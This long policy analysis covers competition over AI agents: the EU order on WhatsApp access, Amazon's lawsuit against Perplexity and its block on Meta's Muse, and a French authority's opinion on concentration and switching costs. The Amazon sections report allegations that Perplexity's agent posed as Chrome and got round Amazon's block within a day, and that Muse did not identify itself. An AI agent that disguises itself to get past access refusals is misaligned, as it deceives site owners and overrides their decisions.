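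This reasoning protects companies that built a business on Meta's earlier promises. But it might also lead a cautious provider to keep its agent or messaging service closed from the start, because a company that has never admitted rivals may run less legal risk than one that admits them and later excludes them.

Steptoe nevertheless expects the main case to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. It also explains that the Commission didn't use the DMA, although WhatsApp is a designated service, because the DMA's interoperability duty lets rival messaging services connect to WhatsApp but doesn't cover AI assistants.

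### Acting before the case is proved

To impose interim measures, the Commission must show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once since 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, warned in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that without the measures, one company might by the end of the investigation have gained a lead too large for others to overcome. AGCM found support for this fear in what Zuckerberg told investors in April 2025. He said people could easily move between impersonal assistants, but that an assistant's memory of its user would become "somewhat more of a differentiator". A rival readmitted in 2029 would face users whose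 existing assistant had built up years of memory about them. It might also have run out of money, since Interaction said the ban would make it much harder to raise capital.

Tipping is still a prediction, and there is evidence against it. Zuckerberg said on the same call that WhatsApp isn't the main messaging app in the United States, yet Muse attracted millions of users in the US and Canada within weeks. An agent can evidently grow fast without a dominant messaging app, though Meta also had Facebook and Instagram to promote it. The courts may be sceptical too. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on a data company, IMS Health, and a court suspended them within months because it doubted both the legal case and whether the harm was irreparable.

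The stronger argument for the order is that issuing it by mistake would do less harm than waiting by mistake. If the Commission is wrong, Meta will have carried some messages for free for up to three years, on terms it chose itself in 2024. If the Commission is right but had waited, a start-up might have closed in 2026, and a fine in 2029 would not have brought it back.

### When a fee works like a ban

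Ribera said the fee was so high that competitors couldn't sustain it, but she gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*), so her judgement is hard to check from her remarks alone. A per-reply fee could have that effect, though. Suppose an assistant pays five cents for each reply and sends a user 20 replies a day. The fees for that user would be $30 a month before computing costs, which is more than the $20 a month OpenAI charges for ChatGPT Plus. At half a cent a reply, they would be $3.

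A rival company can't easily pass the larger sum on to its assistant's users, because Meta AI is free in the same app. Charging Meta AI the same fee wouldn't help much either, because Meta would be paying itself, as Google did in its shopping auction. The fee excludes rivals once it is more than they can earn from a user, and it hurts assistants that people talk to often the most.

Meta complained that the order lets OpenAI "and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay. The complaint has some merit, because OpenAI can afford a reasonable charge, and Luzia grew quickly on WhatsApp while it was still paying. But according to AGCM, Meta had made service messages free for all businesses in November 2024, so the assistants weren't getting special treatment, at least for those messages. The Android Auto judgment allows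 a platform's owner to ask for fair payment in some cases. A final decision could therefore permit a fee based on Meta's costs, even though the interim order doesn't.

### What Muse can draw on

The order returns rival assistants to the contact list but doesn't make them equal to Meta AI, which has a permanent button, a place in the search bar and an option that appears when someone forwards a message. OpenAI told AGCM that Meta AI was also the only assistant available in group chats, and that this mattered because people tend to use the assistant their friends use.

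Muse came out three months after the order. Meta owns WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and Facebook, so it needs only the user's permission to connect Muse to them. The order covers rivals' access and doesn't limit how closely Meta integrates Muse with these apps. AGCM's original complaint, about building Meta AI into WhatsApp, is more relevant to such integration. Meta has already said it wants Meta AI to use people's activity on its apps to personalise answers. It would be natural for Meta to do the same with Muse, where the user allows it.

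Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, but it could later change this policy. It made the opposite choice for Meta AI. In December 2025 it began using people's conversations with that assistant to personalise adverts in most countries, though not at first in the EU or the UK. The promise about Muse also covers conversations and may not cover what happens after a purchase. Many shops report their sales to Meta to find out which adverts worked, so a washing machine bought through Muse could still influence the adverts its owner sees, though this has not been documented.

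### Other people's messages

A shopping agent mostly handles information about its own user, while an agent that manages messages also reads what other people have written. Someone who messages a friend about a diagnosis hasn't agreed to let the friend's agent read the message, and has no setting to prevent it. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, but encryption doesn't protect them once the recipient gives an agent access. If one member of a ten-person group does so, the agent can read what the other nine write.

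Such an agent also affects what its user reads. If it reduces forty unread messages to the three that seem important, the user may never open the rest. Email filters have long hidden messages too, but they mostly remove junk and leave it in a folder that people can check. An agent might wrongly leave out a message from an old friend or a child's school, and the sender would probably assume the recipient had chosen not to reply.

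The provider may have its own reasons to favor some messages. WhatsApp charges businesses to send marketing messages, most of which an agent working purely for its user would hide. A provider could also make a friend's recommendation of a rival agent less prominent, which could slow the rival's growth, since OpenAI calls word of mouth one of the strongest causes of ChatGPT's growth on WhatsApp. There is no evidence that Meta or any other provider favors marketing messages or plays down such recommendations. A user could check by comparing the agent's summary with the full inbox, as long as the inbox remains easy to open. The friend who wrote the message can't make that comparison, and would still have no say over which company's agent reads it if WhatsApp let in more assistants.

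## Amazon's attempts to keep out its customers' agents

The EU's orders on Android and WhatsApp help agents reach their users, but they don't oblige any shop to deal with an agent. Since 2025 Amazon has tried to stop its customers from sending outside agents to its store. It began with Perplexity, an AI search company, and in September 2026 it blocked Meta's Muse. An American appeals court has ruled against Amazon on its main legal claim, but the ruling doesn't force the company to allow agents on its store.

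### From a blocked browser to a lawsuit

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can search Amazon, compare products and buy them through the customer's own account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own user-agent string, the short text with which a browser identifies itself to a website. Amazon therefore could not easily tell the assistant from a person using Chrome.

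Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon later alleged in its complaint that Perplexity got round the barrier within 24 hours by updating Comet. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome, to identify its agents in the store and to respect Amazon's decisions about them. Perplexity had a reason to resist even the demand to identify its agents openly, because agents that identify themselves are easy to block.

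Amazon sued Perplexity in early November. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon said using code instead of a lockpick made the trespass no less unlawful, and that Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying". Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, which carries criminal as well as civil penalties. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under a Californian statute.

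On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems until the case is over. She also ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. Customers had let Perplexity's assistant into their accounts, but in her view it also needed Amazon's permission, which Amazon had refused. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals decision about a company that kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop.

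The injunction was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). EFF, a digital-rights group, then supported Perplexity in the appeal with its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, joined. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, supported Amazon. Publishers may also want to decide whether a subscriber's agent can read their websites.

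### Who "accessed" Amazon

Suppose a Comet user asks for a front-loading washing machine under $700. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on the third machine. The browser clicks, which sends Amazon another request. Perplexity's servers decide what to do next but never contact Amazon themselves. Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity made no direct requests, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

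The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026, mainly because of this arrangement. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The assistant couldn't be the violator either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

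Amazon had compared Perplexity to an arsonist who says, "I didn't send that mail bomb, the postman did" (MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*). The comparison is weak because a postman doesn't know what is in the parcel, while Comet's user asked for the washing machine. But Amazon had a point about control, since the user may type one sentence and Perplexity's servers then determine the next thirty clicks. The judges resolved the doubt in Perplexity's favour partly because courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make it a crime for ordinary people to shop with an agent.

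Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that in *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without going through a user's machine. This distinction makes a company's legal risk depend on where its software runs, which has little to do with harm. Perplexity can see a customer's order history whether the browser runs on a laptop or in a data centre. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, thinks the ruling gives developers a strong incentive to run agents through users' own browsers and devices.

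According to Cooley, the judges were also unpersuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm, finding the claim that the assistant might miss the best price or product weak and abstract, and the security concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The judges were assessing whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence available at an early stage, so better evidence could still change the result.

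### The claims Amazon has left

The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that remain open, including trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property). In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn probably didn't breach the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

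Amazon's terms most directly bind its customers, and few retailers would want to sue their shoppers, though Amazon could threaten to close their accounts. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against people who use Comet. He also cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. Amazon may therefore have other legal grounds for a claim against the company that makes Comet.

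On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with what its own servers do (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers contact its store directly, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

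### The block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, on the evening of 20 September, soon after its launch. Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from the agent, and Meta had declined. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began seeing a popup with the message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the terms they had agreed to.

According to Constantin, Amazon's reasons were that Meta had not told it Muse would visit the store, and that the agent didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also alleged that Muse scraped data from accounts and showed people products without regard to their shopping history. A spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that apps that buy from other businesses for a customer, such as food delivery apps ordering from restaurants, should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions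 about whether to take part.

Meta had already addressed the point about passwords in its launch announcement, which said that Muse "has no visibility into" them because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. Both companies could be right, because Meta's systems may store a password that its AI model never sees. That would protect the customer from the agent's errors but still leave the password with Meta.

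Muse also differs from Comet in where it runs. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse runs on virtual machines in Meta's cloud, so its requests probably reach Amazon from Meta's computers. Meta therefore can't count on the August ruling. OpenAI's Dots would face the same problem because they have their own cloud computers. Traffic from a data centre is also easier to spot than traffic from a customer's laptop, which may be why Amazon could block Muse without first going to court.

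Amazon is also working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot, and has blocked dozens of outside agents in all, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. But its position on Muse may be changing. Herrera's *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (2026) reports that Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to the block by 25 November, with advertising and search as the main issues.

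Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, welcomed Muse. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) contrasts Shopify with retailers that want to keep people's attention so they can sell it to advertisers and suggest extra purchases. Shopify earns most of its money from subscriptions and fees on its merchants' sales, so it gains when an agent brings one of them an order, and it has much less to lose than those retailers if nobody looks at the page.

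### Security, service and advertising

Amazon's security argument is stronger than its failure in court suggests. An outside agent in a customer's account can see addresses and past orders, and can spend money by mistake. In Muse's case the data would go to Meta, which competes with Amazon for advertising. Amazon cannot check that Meta keeps its promise not to use Muse conversations for adverts. A shop can also reasonably want to know which visits come from an agent, if only to work out what happened when a customer disputes an order.

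This is a good reason to make agents identify themselves, but it doesn't justify turning away every agent that does. Amazon could ask for proof that the customer authorised a purchase, or require the customer to approve each payment. Security would be a less convincing explanation if Amazon refused an agent that met such conditions.

The complaint about poor service has a similar weakness. Hendrickson's comparison with food delivery holds only in part. A restaurant may be blamed when an app it never signed up to delivers cold food, but Amazon still packs and delivers the orders that agents place. The customer has also chosen to do without Amazon's recommendations, some of which are adverts. If agents bought worse products, their orders should lead to more returns and complaints than other orders. Amazon could publish this comparison, but only for agents it can identify, which is another reason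 for identification.

Amazon's advertising income was about $68.6 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of its revenue. Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026) puts it at $78 billion for the latest twelve months. Sellers pay to appear high in Amazon's search results because shoppers look there first. An agent can skip the sponsored listings, and Perplexity told the court that "AI agents don't have eyeballs". Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* puts Amazon's customers at more than 300 million, which makes the 2025 figure less than $230 per customer. Amazon would lose only part of that when a customer switched to an agent, because some of the income comes from adverts outside the store and the customer might still browse by hand at times. The sum is still large enough to explain why Amazon would rather keep agents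 out.

A more ordinary problem for advertising is that when an agent opens a sponsored listing, the seller may pay for a click that no person made. Amazon says it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's traffic. This expense is real, but Amazon would avoid most of it if agents identified themselves.

Amazon also has its own shopping assistants. Rufus answers questions about products in the store, and Buy For Me places orders on other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Hendrickson's rule would require Buy For Me to use only shops that have agreed to take part. It would also let Amazon admit its own assistant to its store and exclude every rival.

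Amazon's motives are probably mixed, as Tencent's were when WeChat logged out users of the Doubao phone. The talks with Meta are the best available evidence of how much each motive matters. Advertising and search are evidently important enough to hold up a deal. If passwords were the main obstacle, the companies would probably be arguing about those instead, though they may have already settled the technical questions because those were easier.

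### Three ways for an agent to reach a seller

Comet and Muse use screen automation, which lets them try almost any shop without asking permission first. But a new page layout can confuse them, and the shop may treat them as intruders. A website also limits what they can ask. Someone who wants a caterer to adapt a menu for forty guests may find only a contact form and have to wait for a person to reply.

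A shared commerce protocol gives shops and agents a common format for orders. OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. The agent sends the shop a proposed basket, and the shop replies with the price, tax and delivery options. The shop can then accept or decline the order. Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with Shopify and several large retailers, in January 2026. A shop that uses it publishes a list of the functions it supports, which an agent reads before it starts. Payment can run on a separate standard, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed mandates.

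An agent could also talk to the seller's agent. A caterer's agent, for example, could ask about allergies, propose a menu and quote a price in one exchange. Such conversations are still uncommon because most sellers' assistants, including Amazon's Rufus, serve people on the seller's site or app and don't accept connections from other companies' agents.

| Route | Who can refuse | Who sees the data | Who writes the standard |
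| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen automation | The seller, if it can recognise the agent | The provider can see every page the agent opens, while the seller may think it is dealing with a person | Nobody, though the seller designs the website and sets its terms |
| Shared commerce protocol | The seller, by not joining or by declining an order; the provider, by not listing the seller | The seller gets the details of the order, while the provider also knows the original request and the competing offers | The companies that publish the protocol, or a foundation that takes it over |
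| The seller's own agent | Either side | The seller learns whatever the customer's agent reveals, and the provider can keep the whole conversation | Technology companies or foundations set the message format, and the seller decides what its agent may offer |

Moving from screen automation to a protocol gives the seller a clear way to refuse, which meets most of Amazon's stated objections. The customer gains some security, because the agent no longer needs the password to a shopping account. The agent's provider also gains power. With screen automation, Muse can visit a shop that has no relationship with Meta. If it bought only through a protocol, a shop that hadn't done the technical work would get no orders from it, much like a café whose mini-program isn't connected to Xiaowei.

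Whoever writes the protocol also influences what agents can compare. If it has no field for the cost of repairs, the maker of a washing machine that lasts fifteen years has no standard way to tell an agent about its main advantage. Anyone can use and adapt the commerce protocols from OpenAI and Google for free, but that doesn't give a small shop a vote on the next version. Google handed Agent2Agent, its protocol for conversations between agents, to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to a fund under the same non-profit later that year. These transfers make it harder for one company to change the rules alone, but a provider can still choose which sellers its agent favours and charge sellers, as OpenAI did with its checkout fees.

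A customer's agent has to decide how much to reveal to a shop's agent. If it says that its user will pay up to $700, the shop's agent may recommend a $695 machine even when a cheaper one would do. People make the same mistake when they haggle, but a provider could make it for millions of users at once through a default setting.

These conversations could take place in a closed network or an open one. In a closed network, the provider decides which sellers its users' agents may deal with, as the owner of an app store decides which apps to admit. Meta took a step in this direction in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free agents that only users of its platforms could reach. The provider of a closed network can keep out fraudsters, collect ratings and compensate customers when an agent makes a mistake, but it can also demand a commission from every seller or refuse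 to admit a rival.

In an open network, any customer's agent could approach any seller's agent, just as any browser can open any website. A caterer could take orders from everyone's agents without a contract with each agent provider, and customers could change agents without losing access to the caterer. But somebody has to help agents find sellers and tell honest ones from frauds. If most agents relied on one directory, its owner could sell the best places in it, and the network would favour sellers that pay even though any agent could still approach any seller.

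Amazon has reason to fear an open network even apart from advertising. Customers value Amazon partly because it puts millions of products from different sellers into one format, with one checkout. An agent that can deal with each manufacturer directly makes this less useful. Amazon would still have its warehouses, fast delivery and returns, which an agent can't replace.

### Whom a block protects

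When Amazon blocks Muse, customers who want to include Amazon in a comparison have to search it themselves. Many will, because Amazon has a wide selection and they may already pay for its delivery service. The block then protects a dominant shop from easy comparison and preserves its advertising income. In October, Muse had about 2.5 million daily users, less than 1% of the number of people who shop at Amazon, so for now Amazon probably loses few sales by blocking it.

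Amazon could also lose customers because of the block. A person who asks Muse for a washing machine and gets a good one from a Shopify merchant may not check Amazon. Small shops that welcome agents would gain, at least while the agents still depend on them.

A seller's right to refuse an agent would do more good if Muse or a rival came to handle most people's shopping. The agent's provider might demand a tenth of every sale, and a shop that couldn't refuse would have to pay. If Amazon refused, the agent would be much less useful, so its provider would have a reason to ask for less. A small appliance shop has the same legal right, but hardly anyone would notice if it were missing from the agent's results. The right to refuse therefore helps large sellers most, and they might bargain only for themselves.

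A law that made every shop admit every agent would remove this check, while an unlimited right to refuse would let Amazon choose which agents succeed. A narrower rule would let a shop set security and identification conditions, as long as it applied the same ones to its own assistant and all outside agents. Shops would still argue about which conditions were necessary, as Google and the Commission do over Android. Such a rule also wouldn't settle how money will change hands or whether shoppers want agents at all, two questions that Bishop (2026) raises in *Amazon's fight with Meta*.

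A private deal between Amazon and Meta could turn out worse for users than the block. If Amazon admitted Muse and kept smaller agents out, anyone who left Muse could no longer shop at Amazon through an agent, and a start-up would find it hard to offer a comparable service. In return for access, Amazon might require Muse to take account of its sponsored listings when choosing a product. Users could then buy from Amazon through an agent again, but the agent would be passing on adverts it might otherwise have ignored.

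## The French inquiry into concentration and switching

A private deal between Amazon and Meta would matter less if Muse's users could easily move to another agent. How easily they can move depends on how many good agents there are and how much people lose by switching. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined both questions in *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on competition between AI agents. It found that three companies are far ahead of the others, and that launching an agent is fairly easy but making it grow is hard.

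### How the Autorité gathered its evidence

The Autorité opened the inquiry on its own initiative in January 2026. It received about forty responses to a public consultation and spoke to companies and other regulators. Google, OpenAI, the online retailer Cdiscount and the travel search site Skyscanner gave oral evidence. The opinion doesn't rule on whether any company has broken the law, and its recommendations aren't binding.

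Much of the evidence is testimony from companies with something to gain. The Autorité mostly quotes them without names, so a reader can't tell whether a complaint about a large platform comes from a start-up, a shop or another large platform. The opinion also uses "AI agent" broadly, for chat assistants as well as software that acts for its user. In July no agent available to the French public could complete a purchase alone, so the shopping the opinion describes is mostly people asking for advice and then buying on a shop's own site.

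To see how such advice works, the Autorité asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 opening questions and 200 follow-up questions in late May about shopping for electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87% of the opening questions. When the Autorité asked for specific offers and prices, Gemini used the comparison site Idealo in 87% of its answers. Comparison sites, which once fought Google for a visible place in its search results, now supply Gemini with price information. They may not gain visitors from this, since users can read the prices in Gemini and go straight to the shop.

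For 100 questions about transport, ChatGPT cited 42 different sites and Gemini cited 112. For only 50 questions about hotels, ChatGPT cited 152 and Gemini cited 276. The Autorité warns that these results have no statistical significance. It also queried both services through their developer interfaces, which may not behave exactly like the consumer apps.

### What the 84% counts

According to the opinion, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. The Autorité took the number from an article on the French technology site 01net, which reported an estimate by the data company Sensor Tower. The Autorité doesn't specify whether Sensor Tower counted users, visits or time. Its English press release, *AI agents* (2026), puts the figure next to a remark that a handful of companies have the vast majority of users. An English summary, *Opinion 26-A-05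 of July 17, 2026* (2026), refers only to "the global market".

Measuring concentration by users rather than hours could make a large difference. Someone who opens Gemini once a month and someone who works with Claude all day each count as one user, but the second would account for far more hours. A count of users would also include many people two or three times, once for each company whose product they use.

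The figure is even less useful for judging who handles people's purchases, because it includes ordinary chat assistants and predates both Muse and Dots. A useful figure for personal agents would measure the number or value of the purchases they make, and might rank Meta much higher.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share, which gives the largest companies extra weight, and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten companies with equal shares score 10 × 10², or 1,000.

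The Autorité doesn't calculate the index, but 84% is enough to work out a minimum. Three companies that share 84% produce the lowest total when each has 28%:

3 × 28² = 3 × 784 = 2,352

Any other split gives a higher number. Shares of 29%, 28% and 27%, for example, give 2,354. The other 16% of the market raises the total further, by up to 256 points if one company holds all of it. The real score is probably well above the minimum, because the three companies are unlikely to have equal shares. 01net reported in its headline that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market for the first time, which suggests a share not far below 50%. A hypothetical split of 49%, 25% and 10% would give 3,126.

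Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. If chat assistants and agents form a single market and Sensor Tower's estimate is about right, that market is well above the threshold.

A high score doesn't prove that the leading companies have lasting power, though, because it describes one month and the shares have been changing fast. Gemini went from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million in the year to May 2026, while ChatGPT lost its majority. The underlying models have also become closer in quality. According to a Stanford University report that the Autorité cites, Google, Anthropic and others have narrowed the clear lead OpenAI had in early 2023.

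The index can also be misleadingly low. A market with ten equal providers would score only 1,000, but if users found it almost impossible to leave, each provider could treat its existing users nearly as badly as a monopolist could. Market shares don't measure whether users would leave a provider that treated them badly.

### Why launching an agent is easier than growing one

A company can launch an agent without training its own AI model, which is the most expensive part. It can pay for online access to another company's model, or download one that its developer has released. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. Even Amazon and Apple, which could afford to rely on their own models, use other companies' models in their assistants.

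A newcomer that builds its agent on another company's model depends on that supplier, which is often also its competitor. The supplier can raise prices or change the model, and its terms may forbid customers from using the model's output to build a rival. Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-Americans from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and lifted the restriction a few weeks later. Building an agent that can switch between several models reduces the dependence, and using downloaded models reduces it further, though they may not stay as good as the best commercial ones.

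Growth is harder, mainly because a newcomer has to find users. Google can have Gemini installed on Android phones before anyone buys them, Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta puts Meta AI in WhatsApp, so people come across these assistants without looking for them. As people use them, the companies learn which answers were helpful and can use that information to improve their products.

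Each new user of an agent also costs money. The Autorité cites an estimate that a chatbot's answer cost about 4 cents in 2023, while a complex task that an agent organises costs $1.20 on average in 2026. At that price, someone who delegates five such tasks a day costs the provider about $180 a month. Most tasks are simpler and costs are falling, but a small company, unlike Google, can't afford to give away much of this service while it waits for customers.

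OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless became two of the three leaders without owning a phone operating system or a messaging app. OpenAI was early, and people came directly to ChatGPT. Anthropic reached businesses through other companies' products, such as Slack and Microsoft 365. ICLE, which sent comments to the French inquiry, has cited both companies as evidence that newcomers can succeed. A place in a popular product doesn't guarantee success. Apple built ChatGPT into Siri in 2024, but OpenAI was reportedly disappointed with how few users this brought.

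The Autorité adds that agents seem to lack direct network effects, which helps newcomers, though this may change, given Tencent's test of assistants that contact each other. Agents already have indirect network effects, because more users attract more shops and software developers, which make the agent more useful and so attract more users.

### The case against the integrated companies

The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026) is more pessimistic. The institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, argues that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies, which it presents as a risk to democracy as well as to markets. The paper is advocacy, which is no reason to dismiss it, but its economic and political claims need different evidence.

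The French opinion gives the economic part some support. Google is the clearest example of an integrated company, because it owns data centres, AI models, a search engine, a phone operating system and an agent. Several respondents told the Autorité that companies like this restrict the data and functions that outside agents can use. One described a possible next step, in which a company includes its agent "free" in an office software package, waits for competitors to fail, and then charges separately for it. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and users do benefit from the agent while it is free.

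The title of the institute's paper suggests that today's gatekeepers will also control the new route to customers. The 84% figure fits that argument poorly, since OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leaders, have no designated service under the DMA. But they depend on Google, Microsoft and Amazon for computing power and part of their distribution, so the old gatekeepers could profit from agents they don't run. For this reason, the Autorité wants regulators to watch the investments and partnerships between large technology companies and competing agent providers.

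The political risk is harder to measure. A provider that answers people's questions about the news can influence which events they hear about, even if it never tells them how to vote. According to research the Autorité cites, agents sent news sites less than 1% of their visitors, compared with about 20% from Google's search and news services. These figures leave out people who read an agent's summary and don't visit a news site, so the low share doesn't mean that agents have little influence.

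### How many shoppers agents bring

Less than 5% of visits to French shopping sites came directly from AI agents in mid-2026. The Autorité reports that, according to some of the companies that answered the consultation, this share could rise to between 20% and 25% by 2030. Those companies may have had reasons to make the change look large.

Even at 25%, agents would bring shops less traffic than search engines. In the first half of 2024, French shopping sites got about 39% of their traffic from unpaid search results and another 48% from direct visits. The average shop could survive losing an agent that sent it a few per cent of its visitors. A small, little-known shop that few people visit directly would be more exposed.

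Several obstacles could slow the growth. In a survey by Fevad, the French online retailers' association, 57% of people cited wanting to keep full control as a reason for not letting AI buy for them, and 46% cited payment security. Regular users of AI were less reluctant. Mirakl, a software company, says fewer than 1% of product pages in France give an agent enough information to recommend the product reliably. Mirakl sells a product to fix this problem, so its estimate deserves some caution.

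Visits will also become a worse measure as agents improve. If an agent buys a washing machine through a commerce protocol, the user never visits the shop's website. Agents' share of traffic could stay at 5% while their share of sales rose to 30%. A regulator that wants to know how much shops depend on agents should therefore count orders.

### What a user leaves behind

The Autorité thinks lock-in will grow as people spend time setting up their agents, giving them access to apps and correcting their mistakes. Suppose the owner of the washing machine has used one agent for two years and now wants to leave it. The owner can easily replace some of what the agent has, but may not know that other parts exist.

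| What the user leaves | Example | What it takes to replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | A child's allergy, or the width of the gap in the kitchen | An import tool can move part of it |
| Permissions | The agent may read email but must ask before sending any | The user has to set the limits again |
| Connected accounts | Mailbox, calendar, supermarket and airline accounts | The user has to connect each one to the new agent |
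| Payment set-up | Cards, delivery addresses and approval rules | The user has to enter these in another wallet |
| Learned habits | Which shampoo "the usual" means, and how much detail the user wants | The new agent learns them by asking, watching and getting things wrong |

Unfinished work is another problem. The old agent may be trying to get a refund, watching the price of a flight or reordering coffee every month. If the user closes the account, nobody tells the airline or the coffee company.

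Having to grant permissions again is a burden, but it protects the user, because a new provider shouldn't get access to someone's mailbox merely because the old one had it. A good transfer tool could still list the old permissions and let the user approve them one by one, which would take minutes instead of an evening.

Businesses face larger switching costs, including staff training and multi-year contracts. They also offer an early example of what can happen once customers rely on a service. In April 2026 Anthropic moved its business subscribers to usage-based charges, and some companies found that their bills could double or triple. The Autorité accepts that rising computing costs give providers a reason for such changes, but adds that luring businesses in with low prices and raising them later could be an abuse.

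### How much loss a user will put up with

The opinion contains no estimate of what switching costs an ordinary user, but an invented example shows why even a modest cost matters. Suppose setting up a new agent and correcting its early mistakes takes five hours, and the user values this time at $30 an hour, so switching costs $150. Suppose also that the user makes 40 purchases a year through the agent and looks only one year ahead.

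If the current agent's choices are slightly worse than a rival's, the user gains by switching only when the total loss exceeds $150, or an average of $3.75 per purchase over 40 purchases. Below that, it is reasonable to stay.

But people rarely notice the whole loss. If the user notices only half, the agent can cost them up to $7.50 per purchase before the loss they notice reaches $3.75. Over the year they would lose $300 to avoid a one-off cost of $150. The average Muse purchase is just over $200, so $7.50 is less than 4% of the price, and few people would spot a difference that small without comparing offers themselves.

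The result depends heavily on how far ahead the user looks. Someone who plans for three years spreads the $150 over 120 purchases and should switch if they notice a loss of $1.25 on each. But many people put off tedious jobs even when the savings would justify them, so the one-year view may be closer to how they behave. These losses are also relative to what another agent would deliver, so if every provider favours the sellers that pay it, the user gains nothing by switching, however easy it is.

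A transfer tool that cut the cost of switching to $60 would lower the loss this user tolerates from $3.75 to $1.50 per purchase, or from $7.50 to $3 if the user still noticed only half of the loss. Better information about the agent's choices would also help, because a user who noticed the whole loss would leave at $3.75 even if the cost of switching stayed the same.

### Moving an agent's memory

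Some providers already help new users transfer the information their old assistant has stored about them. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool for this in Claude. The user copies a prepared request from Claude into the old assistant, which replies with a description of what it has stored about them. The user then pastes the reply into Claude. Google introduced a very similar feature for Gemini in France a few weeks later.

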